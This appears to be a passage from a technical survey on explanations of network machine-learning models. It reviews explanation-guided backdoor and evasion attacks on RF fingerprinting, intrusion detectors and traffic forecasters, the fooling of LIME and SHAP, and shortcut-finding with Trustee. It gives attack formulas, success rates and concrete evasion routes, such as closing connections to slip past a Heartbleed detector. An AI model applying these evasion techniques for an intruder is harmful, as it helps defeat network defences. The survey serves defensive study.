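Placement mattered more for recurrent networks. Against them, random noise placed without LIME succeeded between 16% and 75% of the time, while noise in the block LIME selected succeeded at least 96% of the time. The defence is demanding because the operator needs clean, labelled signals amounting to 30% of the training set. A later journal version, *Explanation-Guided Backdoor Attacks Against Model-Agnostic RF Fingerprinting Systems* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2024), extends the evaluation to domain shift, where signals come from conditions unlike those in training.

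An attacker who supplies part of the model can attack more directly, by making the model sensitive to a trigger instead of looking for an existing sensitivity. *Protocol-agnostic and Data-free Backdoor Attacks on Pre-trained Models in RF Fingerprinting* (2025) considers a pre-trained network f that turns a signal into a list of numbers, to which a user adds a classifier of the form Wf(x) + B. The attacker cannot change W or B but can make a trigger move f(x) to a chosen value. Reversing the sign of f(x) is a simple way to shift the predicted class when there are two devices, but with many devices the attacker needs to choose target values more carefully, especially if the devices' signals lie close together.

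### Choosing features to evade an intrusion detector

An intruder who gets no feedback from a detector has to rely on a surrogate model, but attacks computed on neural networks transfer badly to decision trees. *Explainable and Transferable Adversarial Attack for ML-Based Network Intrusion Detectors* (Zhang, Han and colleagues, 2024) presents ETA, an attack designed to overcome this. Its surrogate is an ensemble of neural networks and trees, weighted toward the models that are hardest to fool. ETA then uses an explanation of the surrogate to choose which features to change.

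ETA measures each feature in two ways. Importance is a Shapley value, as in SHAP, but the payoff is how much a set of features S reduces the model's average loss over the whole dataset:

$$v(S)=\mathbb{E}\bigl[\ell(f_\varnothing,y)\bigr]-\mathbb{E}\bigl[\ell(f_S(x_S),y)\bigr]$$

Here ℓ is the loss, f_S is the model's average output when it knows only the features in S, and f_∅ is its output when it knows none. Sensitivity is simpler. The attacker changes one feature alone and records how often the surrogate then classifies malicious flows as harmless. Zhang, Han and colleagues call a feature non-robust if it is both important and sensitive, and ETA changes only non-robust features. For botnet traffic, their examples are:

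| Feature | Importance | Sensitivity | Classified as |
|---|---|---|---|
| Packets with the PSH flag | 0.175 | 0.667 | Robust |
| Packets with the URG flag | 0.100 | 0.351 | Robust |
| Mean packet length | 0.025 | 0.050 | Robust |
| Flow duration | 0.025 | 1.000 | Non-robust |
| Total time between forward packets | 0.0125 | 1.000 | Non-robust |
| Shortest idle time | 0.0125 | 1.000 | Non-robust |

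Here the features worth attacking are among the least important ones. An attacker who ranked features by Shapley value alone would have chosen the PSH flag, and the sensitivity test mostly determines which features are selected. The timing features are so easy to exploit because of how the malicious flows are distributed. When Zhang, Han and colleagues divided the total time between forward packets into 14 ranges, the malicious flows all fell into one range, while the harmless flows were spread over all 14. A small change moves a malicious flow into a range where the detector was trained on only harmless traffic.

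Since trees have no useful gradient, ETA estimates one from the ensemble's outputs. It makes q random changes u₁ to u_q to the chosen features, each scaled by a small step σ, and combines the results:

$$\nabla g(x)\approx\frac{1}{\sigma q}\sum_{i=1}^{q}\bigl[g(x+\sigma u_i)-g(x)\bigr]u_i$$

Here g is the attack's objective, which combines how strongly the ensemble classifies the input as malicious with the size of the change. After each step, ETA restores features that must not change, limits the others to values seen in that type of attack, and recalculates those that depend on each other.

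The success rates below are for traffic from the Mirai botnet:

| Detector | JSMA on a neural surrogate | Carlini-Wagner on a neural surrogate | ETA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neural network | 90.0% | 98.7% | 84.6% |
| Random forest | 0% | 12.1% | 62.8% |
| XGBoost (an ensemble of trees) | 7.4% | 18.1% | 59.4% |
| Kitsune's autoencoders | 1.2% | 2.6% | 69.7% |

The older attacks do better against a neural network like their surrogate, but ETA is much more effective against all the other models. Its average success rate was over 70%. Part of this success comes from using a mixed ensemble as the surrogate. With the ensemble, selecting features improved transfer by an average of 30%, but with a single neural network, it made little difference against most ordinary classifiers. The comparison switches the importance and sensitivity tests on or off together, so it can't show whether the Shapley values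 add anything to the simpler test.

Zhang, Han and colleagues also use the explanation to account for transfer, arguing that an attack on one model works on another when both have learned the same non-robust features. They measure the overlap by dividing the number of shared features by the number of distinct features across both models. If two models have six each and share four, the overlap is 4/8 = 0.5. Attacks computed on one neural detector succeeded 35% of the time against a model with an overlap of 0.42 and 92% of the time against one with an overlap of 0.5. This large increase in success for a small difference in overlap suggests that something else matters too, and the comparison covers only five models.

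Their other evidence is partly circular. They identified the non-robust features by testing where attacks work, then found that attacks almost stopped working after they removed all those features. Detectors trained only on non-robust features were still highly accurate, which is a more useful result for operators. It means an ordinary accuracy test would not reveal that a detector depends on features an intruder can easily exploit.

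On a testbed of 12 servers, the attack reduced the detection rate from 92% to 12% for botnet traffic and from 95% to 5% for password guessing. The attacker knew half the features and a tenth of the data. However, ETA changes features within constraints and doesn't alter the packets themselves, which Zhang, Han and colleagues acknowledge as a limitation.

### Choosing a base station to overload

Operators forecast traffic to decide how much capacity to reserve. In *Spotting Deep Neural Network Vulnerabilities in Mobile Traffic Forecasting* (Moghadas, Fiandrino and colleagues, 2023), an attacker spoils these forecasts by sending extra traffic through one well-chosen base station. The data come from Milan and another European metropolitan area, divided into cells 325 metres wide. Each model reads the last three 10-minute traffic totals for a block of 5 by 5 cells and forecasts the next value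 for the central cell. Some models predict traffic, while others predict how much capacity to reserve and are penalised more for a shortage than for an excess.

Moghadas and colleagues built DeExp, a tool that uses layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) to score the cells. LRP starts from the forecast and divides it among the neurons of each earlier layer in proportion to their contributions. If two neurons contributed 3 and 1 to a neuron with a relevance of 1, they receive 0.75 and 0.25. If they contributed 3 and −1, which sum to 2, they receive 1.5 and −0.5. DeExp then combines the scores for the three time steps into one score per cell, with more weight on recent steps. Recent traffic usually had higher relevance, and the most relevant cell changed over time.

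The busiest cells were not necessarily the most influential. Moghadas Gholian, Fiandrino and colleagues (2025) confirmed this in *DEEXP* by adding traffic to each cell in turn. The correlation between a cell's traffic rank and the damage caused by adding traffic there was between −0.06 and 0.01, so an attacker could not find the most influential cell by picking the busiest one.

In the 2023 experiments, FGSM and BIM spread extra traffic over the block, while DeExp's attack put the same total into the most relevant cell. For the models that reserve capacity, FGSM and BIM mostly caused expensive excess capacity, while the attack on one cell caused many more shortages. For the models that predict traffic, FGSM and BIM always increased the error more than the attack on one cell did. These results contradict the claim in Moghadas and colleagues' introduction that attacking one cell does more damage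 than standard attacks in every configuration. The attack on one cell has a practical advantage because it needs infected phones in only one place.

The 2025 version adds a gradient-based score adapted from Grad-CAM, a method for explaining image classifiers. When the attacker added about 10% to the traffic at cells chosen with this score, the forecast error rose by up to 100%, and with about 20% more traffic it rose by up to 250%. These are the highest values among the most affected tenth of models, so typical damage was smaller.

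At low attack strengths in Milan, the cell where extra traffic caused the most excess capacity was almost always among the three cells with the highest Grad-CAM scores. Three cells chosen at random from the 25 would include it 12% of the time. The match got worse as the attack got stronger, as expected of a gradient-based score, and LRP did slightly better than Grad-CAM at the highest strength.

To cause a particular kind of damage, an attacker needs to know the sign of each cell's score as well as which cells are influential. In 2023, the attack that caused shortages used the cell with the highest score. In the 2025 version, the attacker uses the cell with the highest score to cause excess and the cell with the lowest to cause shortages.

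It is also unclear how an attacker would get the scores. In Moghadas Gholian and colleagues' scenario, the operator runs DeExp and the attacker sees neither the model nor the scores, so the attacker hits an influential cell only by chance. The experiments measure what happens if the attacker always picks an influential cell. They also use scores for the 10 minutes under attack to select the cell, but those scores depend on traffic totals that are complete only when the 10 minutes end. Even an attacker who could read the operator's scores would have to use those for the previous 10 minutes.

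### Limiting access to explanations

An operator could show explanations to fewer people, release them later or make them less detailed. Direct tests of such limits on network models seem to be rare, but the published attacks give some idea of what the limits could achieve:

| Attack | Model that the attacker explains | Would hiding the operator's explanations stop it? |
|---|---|---|
| Zhao and colleagues, fingerprinting | Surrogate trained on the poisoned data | No |
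| Zhang, Han and colleagues, intrusion detection | Surrogate ensemble | No |
| Salmi and Bogucka, modulation | Target model, by the published formula | Not if a surrogate works as well |
| Moghadas Gholian and colleagues, forecasting | Operator's model | Probably, unless the attacker can train a surrogate on similar traffic data |

Secrecy therefore does little against an attacker who has suitable training data, but it matters more when the data are private. Senevirathna and colleagues expect explanations to reach ordinary users through the services they buy, and think clear explanations will help providers keep customers. Attackers could be among the customers who receive these explanations.

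Explanations of two flows are enough to recover a linear detector's weight for every feature that differs between them. Suppose a customer sends flows lasting 2 and 3 seconds and sees SHAP values of 0.30 and 0.20 for duration. The weight must be (0.20 − 0.30)/(3 − 2) = −0.10 per second, so longer flows get lower suspicion scores. With only the scores, the customer would have to change each feature separately to find its weight. This method recovers less about a neural network because the network's gradient differs from input to input.

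Rounding makes this harder but doesn't prevent it. If the operator rounds SHAP values to the nearest 0.1, each value may be off by 0.05 and their difference by 0.1, so the weight could be anything from −0.20 to zero. With flows 10 seconds apart, the same rounding leaves an uncertainty of only 0.01 per second. If the operator publishes only the names of the top features, attackers can't calculate the weight from the explanation, but a backdoor attacker like the one in Zhao and colleagues' experiment needs to know only which feature ranks first. For a traffic forecast, the operator could name a row of five cells instead of one. An attacker who picked at random from that row would have a one in five chance of hitting the right cell, compared with one in 25 without an explanation.

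Every such limit also affects the people who use explanations for their work. An engineer who knows only the row can't tell which base station to protect. A security analyst deciding whether to block a connection needs the reasons with the alert, not a day later, and may be unable to tell a disguised intrusion from a harmless flow if the scores are rounded. Giving full explanations to a small group of staff would avoid most of these problems. Automatic checks, such as those that compare each input's SHAP values with normal ones, can keep using exact values that nobody outside the system sees. In an O-RAN controller, this requires the operator to restrict who can read the explanations in the shared database as well as who can write to it.

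Delaying explanations causes fewer problems when the operator uses them for planning. The influential cells in a traffic forecast change over time, so a report published a week later would help an attacker much less than live scores would. Engineers could still use the report to find cells that are often influential, but they would have to act on it because an attacker could look for the same cells. Delay would give little protection to an intrusion detector that relies on the same few timing features every day.

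## How far explanations of network models can be trusted

LIME and SHAP explain a model's output by running the model on altered copies of the input. For network traffic, many of these copies describe flows that cannot exist, so the explanation depends partly on how the model handles traffic it will never receive.

Most internet traffic uses one of two protocols, TCP or UDP. TCP packets have flags, such as the SYN flag that opens a connection, and UDP packets have none. If SHAP changes a flow's protocol to UDP but keeps its SYN flag, no network could carry the result. Suppose two detectors give these suspicion scores:

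| Flow | Detector A | Detector B |
|---|---|---|
| UDP, no SYN flag | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| TCP, no SYN flag | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| TCP with SYN flag | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| UDP with SYN flag (impossible) | 0.7 | 0.1 |

When SHAP explains the TCP flow with a SYN flag by comparing it with the UDP flow without one, it gives the flag a score of 0.6 and the protocol 0.2 for detector A, but 0.3 and 0.5 for detector B. An engineer would conclude from these scores that the detectors work differently, even though they agree on all real traffic.

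### When two models must get the same explanation

*Protocol-Aware Auditing of Domain-Blind Feature Attribution in Network Intrusion Detection* calls this problem domain blindness. The paper lists rules for valid flows. For example, durations can't be negative, the mean packet length lies between the smallest and the largest, and a flow that doesn't use TCP has no TCP flags. It then proves that an explanation method that runs a model only on valid inputs must give the same explanation for any other model that provides the same information on those inputs.

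The proof follows the method one query at a time as it runs on both models with the same flow and the same random numbers. The first query is the same for both models because the method has no results yet. The query is valid, so both models return the same result. The second query depends only on that result and the random numbers, so it is also the same, and so on until the method stops. The method then has identical records for both models and calculates the same explanation from them.

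If an explanation depends on the model's output for traffic that cannot occur, changing only that output changes the explanation but not the model's behaviour on valid traffic.

Two models may give the same score to every UDP flow but have different derivatives with respect to a TCP flag, because the flag is zero in those flows and the derivative depends on how the score changes as the flag moves away from zero. For an explanation method that uses gradients, the two models therefore provide the same information only if their derivatives match as well as their scores.

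For methods that use random queries, the chance that the two explanations differ is at most the chance that a run includes an impossible query. This bound is useful only if almost every query is valid. If each of LIME's altered copies has a 1% chance of being impossible, a run of 1,000 independent copies has a 99.996% chance of including at least one impossible copy. The researchers didn't measure how often this happens in practice.

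The theorem guarantees consistency, which is weaker than correctness. In the example above, a program could repair the impossible flow by deleting the SYN flag. Both detectors would then get scores of 0.3 for the flag and 0.5 for the protocol. If the program instead changed the protocol back to TCP, both would get 0.7 for the flag and 0.1 for the protocol. Each repair gives the two detectors the same scores, but the two repairs rank the features in opposite orders.

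### Testing protocol-aware explanations

The researchers made protocol-aware versions of LIME, SHAP, integrated gradients and DeepLIFT, a method that compares a neural network's activations on an input with those on a reference input. Protocol-aware LIME repairs each altered copy before running the model. One version of SHAP does the same, but the versions for trees and neural networks only use harmless flows as reference data, so they can still make impossible queries. For integrated gradients and DeepLIFT, the researchers replaced the usual all-zero reference with a real training flow close to the detector's decision threshold.

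They tested these methods on four public intrusion datasets and three families of model: a neural network, a random forest and XGBoost. To measure repeatability, they explained the same flow several times and calculated the overlap between the sets of top-ranked features (shared features divided by distinct ones). The average scores for LIME, calculated from the published values, were:

| Datasets | Standard LIME | Protocol-aware LIME |
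|---|---|---|
| UNSW-NB15 and CSE-CIC-IDS2018, three models each | 1.00 | 0.575 |
| NSL-KDD and CIC-IDS-2017, three models each | 0.31 | 0.58 |

Standard LIME was perfectly repeatable in six settings, where the protocol-aware version was much less so. In the other six, the protocol-aware version was more repeatable. A perfect repeatability score of 1.00 is therefore weak evidence that an explanation is right, especially since a program that ranked features alphabetically would also get one. The experiment doesn't establish that impossible queries caused the perfect scores, because the protocol-aware version both changes how LIME samples its copies and repairs them.

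The researchers also measured faithfulness by replacing the top-ranked features with their average values and checking whether features with larger attributions caused larger drops in the model's score. The correlation changed sign in five of the 12 LIME comparisons, including all four for the neural network. On CSE-CIC-IDS2018, the neural network's correlation fell from 0.49 with standard LIME to −0.30 with the protocol-aware version, meaning that features with larger attributions in the latter tended to affect the score less.

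This test has the same weakness as the methods it evaluates. Average values can describe an impossible flow, such as one that is 70% TCP and 30% UDP. A negative correlation may therefore come from a poor explanation or from the model's response to such flows.

The protocol-aware methods were also slower. The protocol-aware version of LIME took about 1.7 seconds per explanation, up from about 0.1, which is acceptable for an occasional audit but too slow for a control loop that lasts at most a second.

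### When explanation methods disagree

LIME and SHAP ranked the features very differently for the neural network on NSL-KDD. The correlation between their rankings was −0.137, where 1 means the same order, 0 means no relation and −1 means the reverse order. The model and the dataset were the same, so the difference must come from the explanation methods. An engineer who compares two methods to find features to trust may therefore find little agreement.

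The average correlation across all pairs of the 12 model and method combinations was between 0.26 and 0.31, depending on the dataset. It was 0.366 among the protocol-aware combinations and 0.217 among the standard ones. Some of this disagreement is legitimate, because different models may rely on different features.

Closer agreement between explanation methods doesn't necessarily mean better explanations. Protocol-aware integrated gradients and DeepLIFT agreed most closely, with correlations above 0.91 on three datasets, but both were applied to the same network and used the same rule to select a reference flow. They could share an error caused by that choice.

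The researchers also compared explanations with lists of six to eight features relevant to each type of attack in CSE-CIC-IDS2018. For seven types of attack, the best method's top 15 features included 40% to 63% of the listed features. Protocol-aware LIME's top 15 included only 6.4% on average. A low percentage may mean that the explanation is wrong, or that it correctly describes a detector that relies on the wrong features. Distinguishing these cases requires an experiment on the detector.

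### Repairing attacked inputs

The same rules can be used against an attacker. If a gradient attack adds TCP flags to a UDP flow, the repair program sets them back to zero before the detector classifies the flow. With a budget of 0.1 and full access to the neural network, the attacks succeeded on these shares of flows that the network had originally classified correctly:

| Attack | Before repair | After repair |
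|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 63.7% | 51.5% |
| PGD | 74.6% | 58.8% |

Repair therefore stopped only about a fifth of the successful attacks. An adaptive attacker would look for an altered flow z that already satisfies the rules:

$$\max_{z\in\mathcal V,\ \rho(z,x)\le\varepsilon} L\bigl(f(z),y\bigr)$$

Here 𝒱 is the set of valid inputs and ρ measures the size of the change. Repair would not affect this flow. The paper describes the attack but leaves it for future work, so 58.8% may underestimate what such an attacker can do. This figure could also overestimate an intruder's success, because inputs that satisfy these rules may not correspond to any real packets.

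They also tested whether explanations could help an analyst find what the attacker changed. LIME's top-ranked feature was one the attack had changed in 6.4% of cases, and the protocol-aware version raised this to only 15.2%. For the top three features, the overlap was 20.0% with LIME and 38.4% with the protocol-aware version.

Attributions often changed a lot under attack, even with repair. The researchers measured this by cosine similarity, which is 1 when two sets of attributions have the same proportions and 0 when they are unrelated. At a budget of 0.1, the best method, protocol-aware DeepLIFT, scored 0.52. This change isn't necessarily a fault, because FGSM changed the label of about half the flows, and a faithful explanation should change when the model's output changes.

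### Models built to fool LIME and SHAP

The differences between real inputs and altered copies also help a dishonest vendor. Slack, Hilgard and colleagues (2019), in *Fooling LIME and SHAP*, built models that behave badly on real data but appear harmless when LIME or SHAP explains them. They first altered real records as the explanation method would, then trained a random forest to distinguish the altered records from the originals. The finished model e combines two others:

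$$e(x)=\begin{cases}f(x) & \text{if } x \text{ looks like real data}\\ \psi(x) & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

The model f makes the decisions that the vendor wants to hide, and ψ makes harmless ones. LIME and SHAP mostly query ψ, so their explanations describe ψ instead of f. Slack and colleagues report that in tests on criminal-justice and credit data, the explanations no longer marked race or gender as important, even though f used only those features.

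The same method could hide a flaw in an xApp. A vendor might sell an intrusion detector that ignores every flow from one port, and use ψ to make the port look irrelevant. Hiding the flaw might be easier than with credit records, because some of the explainer's altered copies, such as a UDP flow with TCP flags, can't be real traffic. Making the queries obey protocol rules would remove that clue. But protocol-aware LIME still draws many features separately, which can produce legal combinations that rarely occur in real traffic, and the vendor could train f's gatekeeper to recognise these.

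*Unfooling Perturbation-Based Post Hoc Explainers* (2022) uses anomaly detection to find models that fool explainers by treating altered inputs differently, and to improve the explanations of those models. This defence reduced the effect of the attack on several datasets and worked better for SHAP than for LIME, because SHAP's altered inputs are more realistic. *SHLIME* (2025) proposes another defence against the same attack.

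An operator with access to the model's parameters could use a method that reads them directly. *A Comparative Analysis of DNN-based White-Box Explainable AI Methods in Network Security* (Arreche and Abdallah, 2025) adapts the attack by Slack and colleagues to three intrusion datasets and reports that integrated gradients, DeepLIFT and layer-wise relevance propagation were highly robust. This is good evidence that these methods resist that attack, which was designed for LIME and SHAP, but not that they are safe against a vendor who targets them. *When and How to Fool Explainable Models (and Humans) with Adversarial Examples* (Vadillo, Santana and Lozano, 2021) describes earlier work that retrained image classifiers so that gradient-based explanations no longer highlighted the relevant regions, while accuracy stayed the same.

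### Changing the label but keeping the explanation

An attacker who didn't build the model can still manipulate an explanation through the input. *Interpretation of Neural Networks is Fragile* (Ghorbani, Abid and Zou, 2017) showed that small changes to photographs could alter the explanations from several methods, including integrated gradients and DeepLIFT, without changing the predicted label. An intruder would usually want to change the label while keeping the explanation normal-looking.

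To get it, the attacker can add a second term to an ordinary evasion attack:

$$\min_{\lVert\delta\rVert\le\varepsilon}\;L\bigl(f(x+\delta),t\bigr)+\lambda\,\bigl\lVert A(x+\delta)-m\bigr\rVert_2^2$$

The first term pushes the model towards the wrong label t. The second keeps the attributions A close to m, the explanation the attacker wants people to see, and λ balances the two terms. *Interpretable Deep Learning under Fire* (2018) develops an attack on both the label and the explanation for four types of explanation method. *Unveiling Vulnerabilities in Interpretable Deep Learning Systems with Query-Efficient Black-box Attacks* (2023) does this without access to the model's parameters, and its attacked images have explanations similar to those of the originals.

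SHAP values can't all stay the same when a model's output changes, because their sum changes with it. But an analyst may not notice the difference. Suppose a detector raises an alarm when its output is above 0.5, and an attacker lowers the output for an intrusion from 0.90 to 0.49. The SHAP values must then fall by 0.41 in total. If 41 minor features each lose 0.01, the three most important features can keep the same values, and a screen that showed only those three wouldn't change.

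A believable explanation might even make an attack more effective. Vadillo and colleagues point out that it could convince an expert that a wrong label is right. A security analyst may depend on the explanation more than someone checking a photograph, because people can usually see what is in a photograph but an analyst can't judge a network flow from a list of 80 numbers. However, these attacks on explanations were tested on images, and an intruder would also have to produce the required features with real packets.

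### Finding shortcuts before deployment

Explanations are probably most useful before deployment, when engineers have time to check them with experiments. Jacobs, Beltiukov and colleagues (2022), in *AI/ML for Network Security*, present Trustee, a program that copies a trained model's decisions into a decision tree small enough for an engineer to read. It works as follows:

1. Trustee takes a random sample of the data, typically 30%, and trains a tree to reproduce the labels that the model gives to these inputs.
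2. It finds inputs on which the tree and the model disagree, adds them to the data with the model's labels, and trains another tree. It typically does this 50 times.
3. It keeps the tree that matches the model best and removes all but the branches that classify the most inputs.
4. It repeats the whole process about ten times and chooses the tree that agrees most often with the others.

Trustee runs a model only on recorded inputs, so a model that recognises altered copies of inputs, like the one built by Slack and colleagues, would have none to detect. An engineer can check the decision tree Trustee produces for shortcuts, which are patterns that predict the label in one dataset but would not in a real network.

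Jacobs and colleagues found that a neural network had learned a shortcut for distinguishing VPN traffic, which is sent through an encrypted tunnel, from other traffic. The network reads the first 784 bytes of each exchange, and its published results were almost perfect. A tree with only three decisions reproduced all the network's labels on the test data. The tree's first decision used byte 49, which has nothing to do with encryption. About 90% of the VPN recordings lacked a header that the other recordings had, so the later bytes were in different positions. In the VPN recordings, byte 49 was usually a protocol number, 6 or 17. In the others, it was part of a computer's hardware address, which was usually larger.

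To check this, Jacobs and colleagues changed bytes in the test data and measured the network's F1 score:

| Bytes changed | F1 score |
|---|---|
| None | 0.955 |
| The three bytes used by the tree | 0.955 |
| 32 to 63 | 0.856 |
| 0 to 63 | 0.734 |
| 0 to 127 | 0.398 |

The tree had matched every label on the test data, but it wrongly predicted that changing the three bytes would make the network misclassify all the VPN traffic. The change had no effect. The tree did lead Jacobs and colleagues to the right part of the input, and the larger changes confirmed that the network depended on the headers.

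The second model, a random forest trained on CIC-IDS-2017, detects Heartbleed, an attack that tricks a server into sending back private data from its memory. The tree separated all the Heartbleed flows by the size of the server's largest packet. When Jacobs and colleagues removed this feature, the total time between the server's packets worked almost as well, because the recorded attacks never closed their connections. They then generated 1,000 new Heartbleed attacks that closed the connection after each response. The forest detected none of them, although the packets were about as large as before. An intruder could therefore evade this detector by closing the connection, without computing a gradient.

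The third model classifies traffic from individual bits in the packet headers. Its tree relied on the time-to-live field, a number that starts at a value set by the sender and falls by one at each router. In the dataset, the harmless traffic came from inside the network and the attacks from outside, so this field indicated which side a packet came from. On traffic from a university campus, the model detected none of 1,344 denial-of-service flows and 14% of port scans. Another intrusion detection system had labelled this traffic, so some labels may be wrong, but labelling errors could hardly explain so many missed attacks.

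Willinger, Ferreira and colleagues (2025), in *When Something Looks Too Good To Be True, It Usually Is!*, extend the argument to nine networking models from eight papers, including Kitsune and two transformers. They judge that none can be trusted outside its original setting and trace every problem to the training data. The paper is an editorial that was not peer reviewed, and Trustee's developers wrote it after an informal search. Its experiments with new attacks and campus traffic are stronger evidence than its overall verdict on the nine models, but they cover only a few of them.

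Trustee also needs an expert to recognise a shortcut, and a model isn't necessarily sound just because the expert finds no shortcuts. A backdoor would be particularly hard to find. If its trigger never occurs in the recorded data, Trustee has no examples of how the model responds to it, and if the trigger is rare, Trustee may remove the branch that contains it.

### What removing a shortcut achieves

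An engineer who finds a shortcut can delete the feature and retrain the model, but the model may find another. Jacobs and colleagues removed the time-to-live field and other important features from the detector that used packet bits until only the bits for TCP options remained. Its F1 score on the original dataset was still 0.990. *Protocol-Aware Auditing* also found many redundant features. It used protocol-aware integrated gradients to choose features and removed 90.5% of the inputs on average, with a median loss in F1 of less than one percentage point. Collecting better data is therefore often more useful than deleting features one by one.

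Even a successful repair protects against only some attacks. Suppose a detector adds up weighted features and raises an alarm when the total exceeds a threshold. The shortcut has a weight of 3, and 100 other features have a weight of 0.1 each. An intrusion scores 2 points above the threshold. The intruder can evade the detector by changing the shortcut from 1 to 0, which lowers the score by 3.

Suppose the engineer removes the shortcut, the other weights stay the same, and the intrusion scores 1 point above the new threshold. No single feature can now lower the score by more than 0.1, but an attacker who changes all 100 remaining features by 0.1 lowers it by 100 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 1, enough to reach the threshold. Before the repair, changing every feature by 0.1, including the shortcut, would have lowered the score by only 1.3, which was not enough to reach the old threshold. The repair therefore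 stops the easy attack through the shortcut but makes a gradient attack easier.

Retraining would also change a real model's weights, so its robustness could go up or down. Jacobs and colleagues measured accuracy after removing features but didn't run gradient attacks on the retrained models. An operator would need to test a repaired detector both on traffic from another network and against adaptive attacks.

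### What security staff need

Security staff must decide whether an alert is real and what to do about it. *Protocol-Aware Auditing* cites a 2023 study by Mink and colleagues of how practitioners view machine-learning security tools. From this and related work, it concludes that explanations must help people verify alerts, investigate them and reason about what follows. The explanations must also suit the task and the way a security team works.

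SHAP values alone do little to help an analyst interpret an alert or an engineer decide whether to install a detector. If the SYN flag in an alert has a SHAP value of 0.3, the analyst still doesn't know whether the flow was a port scan or a faulty program. The original packets, the machine's normal behaviour and related alerts would help the analyst find out. The engineer needs different information, such as the tree that revealed the VPN shortcut and the results of tests on new traffic.

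Nobody has yet shown that the protocol-aware explanations or Trustee's trees improve these decisions. The audit didn't test them with analysts, and Jacobs and colleagues call for user studies with network operators and security experts. A useful study would give analysts the same alerts with and without explanations, include some misleading explanations, and count how many intrusions the analysts miss and how much harmless traffic they block.
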